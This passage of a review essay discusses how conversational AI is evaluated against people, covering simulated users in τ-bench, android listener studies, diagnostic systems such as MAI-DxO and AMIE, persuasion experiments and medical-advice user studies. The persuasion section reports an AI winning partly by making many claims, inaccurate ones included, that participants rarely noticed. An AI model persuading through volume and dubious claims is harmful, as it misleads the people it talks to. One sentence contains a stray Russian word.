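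Substitution works best when the situation limits what a good reply could be. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write conversations with a goal, such as planning a trip or teaching a novice to follow a recipe. Models then wrote replacements for individual turns. Five annotators, who didn't know which reply was the writer's, compared each replacement with the original for content and style and judged whether the replacement was reasonable.

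To check whether such a comparison makes sense, the researchers had GPT-4o write two replies at each of 100 points in these conversations and two answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. GPT-4o then judged the pair to be similar in content for 93% of the conversation points and 74% of the questions. This supports supplying context, since a reference reply is of little use when many different replies would be as good. However, two replies from one model may be similar more often than replies from two people would be.

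A reply can also be good without resembling the original. In one example, the writer's reply recommended a particular pickup truck, while the model asked about budget, passengers and intended use. An annotator gave the model the lowest score for content, though a customer might well have preferred its questions.

In the Lisbon example, substitution could test the reply to the news about the knee, but only a live conversation would test whether the helper asks about the friend.

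### Shared history, game worlds and robots with a job

Some speech events, such as catching up and reminiscing, need partners who have talked before. Skantze and Doğruöz describe a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues in which pairs of crowd workers held five sessions of 14 messages each. The workers learned about each other's interests and discussed them again in later sessions. For privacy, they played invented characters, so they shared a history only within the study.

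Unlike a single conversation, repeated sessions can test whether a chatbot remembers what its partner said last week, but they don't give the partners a reason to keep talking. Skantze and Doğruöz doubt that people would return without being paid, and note that the study didn't analyse whether its later sessions contained a wider range of speech events.

A simulated world can give both partners a reason to talk. In a text-adventure game, players get their roles and goals from the setting. In 2022, an AI system called CICERO matched expert human players at Diplomacy, a board game in which players have to negotiate and build trust. In a 2023 simulation of a small town, characters run by a language model made small talk, caught up with one another and planned a Valentine's Day party.

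The town had no human participants, so it shows that a setting can produce varied conversation, but not how a person would have experienced it. Diplomacy has real people who want to win, which gives them an unusually strong purpose, but we may learn little about planning a holiday with a friend from how people negotiate with an opponent in a game.

People need less of a briefing when a robot has a recognisable role. Skantze and Doğruöz cite an analysis of a robot receptionist, whose visitors mostly asked about its surroundings and its job. People saw a receptionist's desk and inferred what they could usefully ask. Such a role gives the test a natural purpose, but ties its result to one role and one place.

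### Judging a robot by watching its listener

Researchers testing a robot can also study how the user behaves. *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2023) reports such a study, using a human-looking android at Kyoto University. Sixty-nine students each talked to it for eight minutes about difficulties during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its role was to listen attentively. The android ran by itself in 20 conversations, and a hidden person spoke through it and controlled its gaze and gestures in the other 49.

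The researchers cut the recordings into 924 one-minute clips and removed the android's voice and image, leaving only the student. Five judges watched each clip and guessed whether the student's partner was a human or an autonomous system. The share who guessed "human" was the clip's human-likeness score. The average score, calculated from the published counts, was 0.53 when a person operated the android and 0.33 when it ran by itself, so the students' behaviour carried some information about their partner.

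Scores were higher when students talked for more of the time (a correlation of 0.35) and used more different words (0.33), and lower when they paused longer before speaking (−0.35). A statistical model using 17 such behaviours predicted a conversation's score with an average error of 0.146 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers don't report the error from guessing the average score every time, so it is unclear how much the model improves on that.

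This design compares a person and a machine in the same body and the same role, which few text studies can match. Voice is still a confound, because the operator's real voice came through the speaker, whereas the android normally has a synthetic one. Students may have responded to the voice rather than to how well their partner listened.

The score rose with students' belief that the android had understood them (0.39), but fell with their belief that a human was operating it (−0.30). The second result is puzzling, and the researchers don't explain it. It is a reason to be careful about calling the score human-likeness.

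Later work in Kyoto suggests that the signs of a human-like partner in users' speech depend on the kind of conversation. In *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* by Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2024), people talked to an android that was either voiced by a human operator or autonomous. When the android acted as a listener, people spoke in slightly longer stretches with the operator (10.6 characters against 9.9). When it interviewed them for a job, they spoke in shorter stretches with the operator (11.5 against 14.0). Длинные answers would therefore be a sign of a human-like partner in the listening scenario but not in the interview.

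Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of User Behaviors for Objectively Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found a similar reversal in users' ratings. Stumbling over words was associated with higher ratings in job interviews and lower ratings in first meetings. But all the interviews used the autonomous android and all the first meetings used an operator, so the scenario alone may not explain the reversal.

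### When a machine plays the customer

Human testers are slow and expensive, so many recent benchmarks replace them with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person with a goal. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes τ-bench, one of the best known of these benchmarks. In τ-bench, a simulated customer has private instructions, such as returning part of an order. The agent, the system under test, can look up and change records but must follow company policy. It succeeds only if the records end up exactly as they should and it has given the customer all the required information.

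τ-bench has much of what Skantze and Doğruöz asked for, because both sides know their situation and the purpose decides the score. It has no human in the agent's role, however. It can show how often an agent completes a return, but not whether a person would have done better.

The score also depends on who plays the customer. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept the same agent, GPT-5.5, and changed only the simulated user across 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated user broke its own instructions, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. For example, one simulated user gave its name and phone number in its first message.

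When the simulated user volunteered information, the success rate hardly changed, but in successful conversations the agent needed about one fewer action in the records or other tools. The simulated user had done some of the information gathering that was meant to test the agent. Jain and Sandhu used the same language model to write the rules for a faithful user and to grade the conversations, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

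### How closely simulated users match people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did.

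| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues also combined similarity of behaviour, success rates and ratings into one index from 0 to 100. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made a simulated user more humanlike in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

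The people in this study also disagreed with the official scores, judging 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful. An agent marked as failing may have found another acceptable solution, or correctly refused something that policy didn't allow. A definite purpose therefore doesn't guarantee a valid score. The Lisbon scoring sheet would have the same weakness if it listed only one correct hotel.

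Seshadri and colleagues tested people in four countries and found that the error varied with the task and the speaker. American participants succeeded in 30.8% of the hardest tasks, in which simulated users had never succeeded, but in only 39.0% of those in which simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this pattern would appear even with perfect simulation, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and some tasks probably failed all five by chance.

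The differences between speakers are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated results differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A benchmark with one simulated customer would not have shown either difference.

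Simulated users are improving. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that UserLM-2.0, a model trained to simulate users, produced conversations that were both natural and faithful to the task 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier release. Real conversations were still much more natural.

Researchers can use substitution to check a simulated user too. *Real or Robotic?* (2024) had models write a user's next message after a chatbot's first reply and compared it with what the real user had written. *UXBench Pro* (2026) replaces the real user with a simulated one in 150 real sessions, from an early, middle or late turn through to the end. It compares reactions separately from wording, because a simulated user can sound like a person and still be satisfied when the person would have complained.

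Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. This seems a reasonable use of a limited budget. But to find out whether a chatbot converses as well as a person, researchers would also need to put people in the chatbot's role for the smaller set.

### Speech events as a recipe for dialogues

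Models can write the scenarios as well as act in them. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (Njifenjou, Sucal and colleagues, 2025) uses the speech event taxonomy to generate training data. A model first invents two characters. The program picks one of 29 event types, and the model, as narrator, writes the common ground that explains why the characters are talking. Two copies of the model then hold the conversation. When the roles are unequal, as in asking a favour, each copy gets its own instructions.

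The result is about 493,000 dialogues in English and 28 other languages, far more than a team could collect from volunteers. Researchers could use the same steps to draft briefings for human participants. The dialogues can't serve as a human baseline, because no people took part and the common ground is only a language model's prediction of what two such people would share.

### Thin briefings and low stakes

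Skantze and Doğruöz themselves raise the problem that crowd workers playing a role may not care how it turns out. Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. The researchers attributed 62.2% of failed conversations with people to user error, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. They explain the difference by the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people naturally introduce. But people may also read the instructions less carefully when they are only pretending to return a lamp than when they want a real refund.

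Low stakes affect conversations with both kinds of partner, so their effect may partly cancel out in a comparison. To raise the stakes, researchers could pay a bonus for a good plan or recruit people who are about to book a real trip. Real trips vary, so the results would be noisier and the study would need more conversations.

A briefing also gives partners much less shared knowledge than friends have. The traveller's card lists a bad knee, but a friend would also know about last summer's missed train and who is paying for dinner. A short briefing is still a fair imitation of using a general assistant, since users often have to explain their situation from the beginning. But it is a poor substitute for months of conversation with a companion chatbot, so researchers studying that use would need repeated sessions or participants who already share a history.

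The choice of scenarios introduces another bias. Suppose judges prefer a chatbot to people in 60% of planning conversations and 35% of conversations about bad news. If planning makes up 70% of the test and bad news the rest, the chatbot wins 52.5% of comparisons overall. If those proportions are reversed, it wins 42.5%, so a developer could turn a loss into a win by changing only the mix of scenarios.

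Open conversation also weights some kinds of talk more than others, and small talk can get nearly all the weight, as it did in the Meena evaluation. With scenarios, the weights are at least visible, and other researchers can recalculate the result with their own. Developers can base the weights on records of actual use and let outsiders write some of the scenarios.

Good results in several scenarios don't show that a chatbot can converse well in general. Sixteen speech events are a small sample of what people do in conversation. If a chatbot's win rate has a standard deviation of 12 points across events, the 95% margin of error on its average over 16 events is about 6 points either way, however many conversations researchers collect for each event. Even that margin is valid only if they drew the events at random from the range of conversations they want to make a claim about, and nobody has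 a complete list to draw from.

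## Comparisons with people in a working role

If a developer wants to know whether a chatbot can do a particular job, researchers can compare it with people who already do that job and count how often each succeeds. They don't need a sample of everything people do in conversation. The human partner is a doctor or a fundraiser, for example, instead of an anonymous stranger. Researchers can check the diagnosis or the donation, so nobody has to judge who sounds more human.

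Several of these comparisons have heavily favoured AI. Their conditions still need checking, because a test can prevent professionals from using the tools and habits that make them good at their work.

### Doctors without a patient

In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* between doctors and its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Nori, Daswani and colleagues had described the method in an earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave the doctor or the AI a two- or three-sentence summary of each. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil. The doctor or the AI could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

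A language model called the Gatekeeper answered requests using the full case file. It refused vague requests and never interpreted a result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when the file didn't contain a test, which suggested that the test was irrelevant, so the researchers had it invent a plausible result instead. A second model, the Judge, compared each diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counted as correct, because the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Doctors checked 112 of the Judge's verdicts and disagreed with five.

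EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on the difficult cases. Doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the earlier version of the study barred doctors from using textbooks and imaging resources or consulting colleagues, and that it tested only 21 doctors. In the published results, access to references raised the doctors' score on the difficult cases by 14 points, but MAI-DxO still scored 47 points higher.

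The doctors still had no colleagues to consult, although a generalist who suspected a rare tumour would normally ask a specialist. In MAI-DxO, according to Nori and colleagues, a single language model plays a group of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. The study compared MAI-DxO with individual doctors, so we don't know how a panel of human doctors would have done.

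Spending could also have distorted the comparison, since ordering more tests can improve the chances of a correct diagnosis. In the 2025 version, doctors scored 20% and spent an average of $2,963 per case. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% but spent $7,184, so it is a poor comparison. A cheaper version scored 79.9% and spent $2,397, less than the doctors did, so extra spending explains very little of the AI's lead.

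The format is a more serious limitation. Doctors presumably do better than 47% with real emergency patients, whom they can see and examine. The Gatekeeper is also unusually easy to question, because it never forgets when the pain began or misunderstands a question, and it answers in clinical language. MAI-DxO's score is good evidence that it can choose what to ask, but not that it can get the answer from a frightened patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will independently assess the same patients.

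### Actors, then real patients

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared Google's medical chatbot AMIE with primary care doctors in text consultations with actors playing patients, a format based on the practical exams that doctors take. The actors rated AMIE significantly better on 24 of 26 qualities. Specialists who assessed the consultations rated it better on 28 of 32, and preferred its diagnoses and treatment plans.

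The human partners were suited to the job, but they had to do it through a chat window. A doctor who is used to seeing and talking to patients may type short replies that seem curt, while a language model can easily produce courteous paragraphs. The long list of wins is also weaker evidence than it looks, because actors may form one overall impression of a consultation, as the users in the 2026 survey on emotional support seemed to. A pleasant manner could then raise most of the 26 ratings together.

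The actors weren't ill, so their health couldn't improve or worsen. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients at a primary care clinic chatted with it before urgent appointments, and their doctors could read the transcript or a summary. The doctors completed 60 surveys, 16 of them without having had a chance to read anything AMIE produced. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment in 57%. They called it harmless in 68% and were neutral in 30%, so they could have called it harmful in at most one.

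In these surveys, doctors judged whether AMIE had helped them, which the earlier ratings did not measure. Nobody compared AMIE with a nurse asking the same questions. The doctors' judgments may be more useful to a clinic than knowing whether AMIE does better than a doctor in a text chat, but they don't show that patients got better care. Evidence from real patients is still fairly scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios.

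### Debaters, canvassers and a faster typist

Researchers can measure the outcome of persuasion within minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as the difference from that group.

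The human persuaders had far more advantages than the volunteers in the Meena study. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they thought they could argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, practised on real participants and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

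| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The table compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. By the same method, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Debaters made about 50% more factual claims after coaching, but their improvement in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

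Length and speed were the obvious confounds. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. At their pace, the debaters would have needed nearly nine minutes to send a message as long as the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending it.

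The restricted AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. This is much better evidence of equality than BlenderBot's 49%, because the margin is well below the unrestricted AI's four-point lead. But the experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages also made it seem more human to participants, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. However, they rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker, said they had learned less from it and enjoyed the conversation less.

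Whether the AI's speed makes the comparison unfair depends on what the comparison is meant to show. A political campaign that replaces its volunteers with an AI gets the speed too, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one. The restricted version, which didn't beat the debaters, is the better test of whether the AI argues better message for message. The interface may also have exaggerated the difference in speed, because people couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, as they can in an ordinary messaging app.

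Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the partner had made things up. A persuader could thus do well on this outcome by making many dubious claims, which few people would call conversing well. An evaluation of persuasion should report the accuracy of the persuader's claims alongside the change in opinion.

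### A pound for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a British firm, AppcoUK, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This test compares against experts and measures an outcome that costs participants money. It also suited the canvassers in one respect, because their firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. But the firm had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors in that time, about £36 each, and persuading someone to give £36 is a different task from persuading a paid participant to share a pound they have just received. The canvassers also had to work with strangers by text, where a talent for putting people at ease in person may be of little use.

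The results also depend on when the outcome is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on political opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1 to share, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either kind of partner.

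### The model alone and the model with a user

A chatbot that can produce the right answer may still fail to communicate it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

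Participants read a scenario, then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
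|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the people with a model had named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

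The conversations show where the answers went missing. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, *k* the share of those in which the user includes one in the final answer, and *s* the share of the remaining conversations in which the user finds one without the model's help. The share of users who succeed is then

*c* = *mk* + (1 − *m*)*s*

*m* averaged about 69% across the three models, well below the 95% they achieved alone. Often the model had too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information needed for the diagnosis. In seven of those, the user supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes of their own. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was told to seek emergency care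 and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was even larger. If *c* is at most 34.5% and *m* is 69%, *k* is at most 50%, so at least half of the users who saw a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The mix of good and bad suggestions helps explain this. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Users had to pick out the good suggestions without medical training, and only 39% of the conditions they named were correct, slightly more than the 34% for the models' suggestions.

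The comparison with the models alone exaggerates how much the users contributed to the failure, because the models received a complete account written by doctors, which no patient would type. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Even so, the results count against the usual way of testing medical chatbots, since neither exam questions nor language models playing patients predicted how people would do.

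### Why the pair may be the right thing to test

The argument for testing user and system together is that a patient at home has to supply the information and decide what to do with the advice. A model that asks a good follow-up question raises *m*, and one that gives a clear recommendation instead of a list may raise *k*. Neither improvement would show up in a test where the model reads the full case and answers once. Microsoft's study also hides problems at both steps, because its Gatekeeper answers every reasonable question accurately and the AI makes the final decision itself.

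Experts have this difficulty too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without, although the AI alone did better than either group. In another, doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and the model alone again did better.

A developer choosing between two models can't recruit 1,298 people for every version, so it can reasonably test the models alone, on the grounds that the results still show what each model is capable of and that users will learn to get more out of it. Those grounds don't justify telling patients that a chatbot will help them as much as its exam score suggests.

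Testing the pair also changes which human comparison makes sense. Bean and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who had their usual resources, which is the choice most of us face when we feel ill at home. That comparison doesn't show whether a doctor would have done better in the same chat window. To find out, researchers would need another group to describe the same scenarios to a doctor or nurse by text. The professional would also receive incomplete first messages, so this group would let researchers measure how much of the loss a good questioner can prevent.

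*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes one comparison of pairs, a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools who were learning mathematics on a platform called Eedi. When a student started a tutoring chat, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching. Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for everything it sent. The students who had LearnLM were better at applying what they had learned to something new.

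This is a strong outcome because a student can't achieve it just by liking the tutor. Both sides also worked in text on a platform where the human tutors normally teach, so the medium was less of a handicap than for AMIE's doctors. But the trial compared a tutor working alone with a tutor supervising a model, and the supervisors may have stopped or improved some poor replies. The result therefore supports giving tutors such a model more than replacing them with one. The trial was also small, and its researchers call it exploratory.

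### Talk with no agreed outcome

All these designs depend on knowing what the conversation was supposed to achieve. Two friends who talk all evening may be unable to name anything their conversation achieved. Much casual talk and companionship is like this, so there is no diagnosis to check and no obvious professional to compare a chatbot with. Counselling is somewhere in between, because researchers can compare clients' symptoms after several weeks with a counsellor or a chatbot, but a client may value being understood even if the symptoms don't change.

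Measures that look like outcomes can mislead here. Hours of use and return visits may reflect habit, as Roller and colleagues worried. A loneliness questionnaire is a better measure, but a chatbot could make someone less lonely tonight and less likely to call a friend this month.

The most promising approach is probably to compare the chatbot with whatever it would replace. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point about persuasion, where the effect on society depends on what people would otherwise have read or heard. For companionship, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to several weeks of regular chats with a chatbot or with another person, or to carrying on as usual. They could measure loneliness and time spent with friends during the study and again some months later. The persuasion effects faded quickly, which suggests that researchers would learn little about the following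 months from a questionnaire at the end of one chat.

Such a study should tell participants truthfully what they are talking to. It should also let them get to know their partner, since Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. It is much harder for a companion chatbot to outperform a friend than to outperform a crowd worker.

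Researchers could also let participants set the purpose. Before each chat, a participant might write that they want cheering up, or just company while they cook, and afterwards say whether they got it. Researchers could then judge casual talk by the participant's standard instead of their own idea of a good conversation. But people often don't know what they want from a chat until they have had it, and declaring a purpose would make the chat less casual.

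For casual talk alone, a choice may be more informative than a rating. After several conversations with each partner, participants could choose one for their next paid session. To separate liking from habit, researchers could ask again after a few weeks without either partner. This would come close to answering what Facebook's researchers originally wanted to know, whether people would rather talk to the machine, but the answer would come from people who knew both partners instead of judges who had read one short chat.
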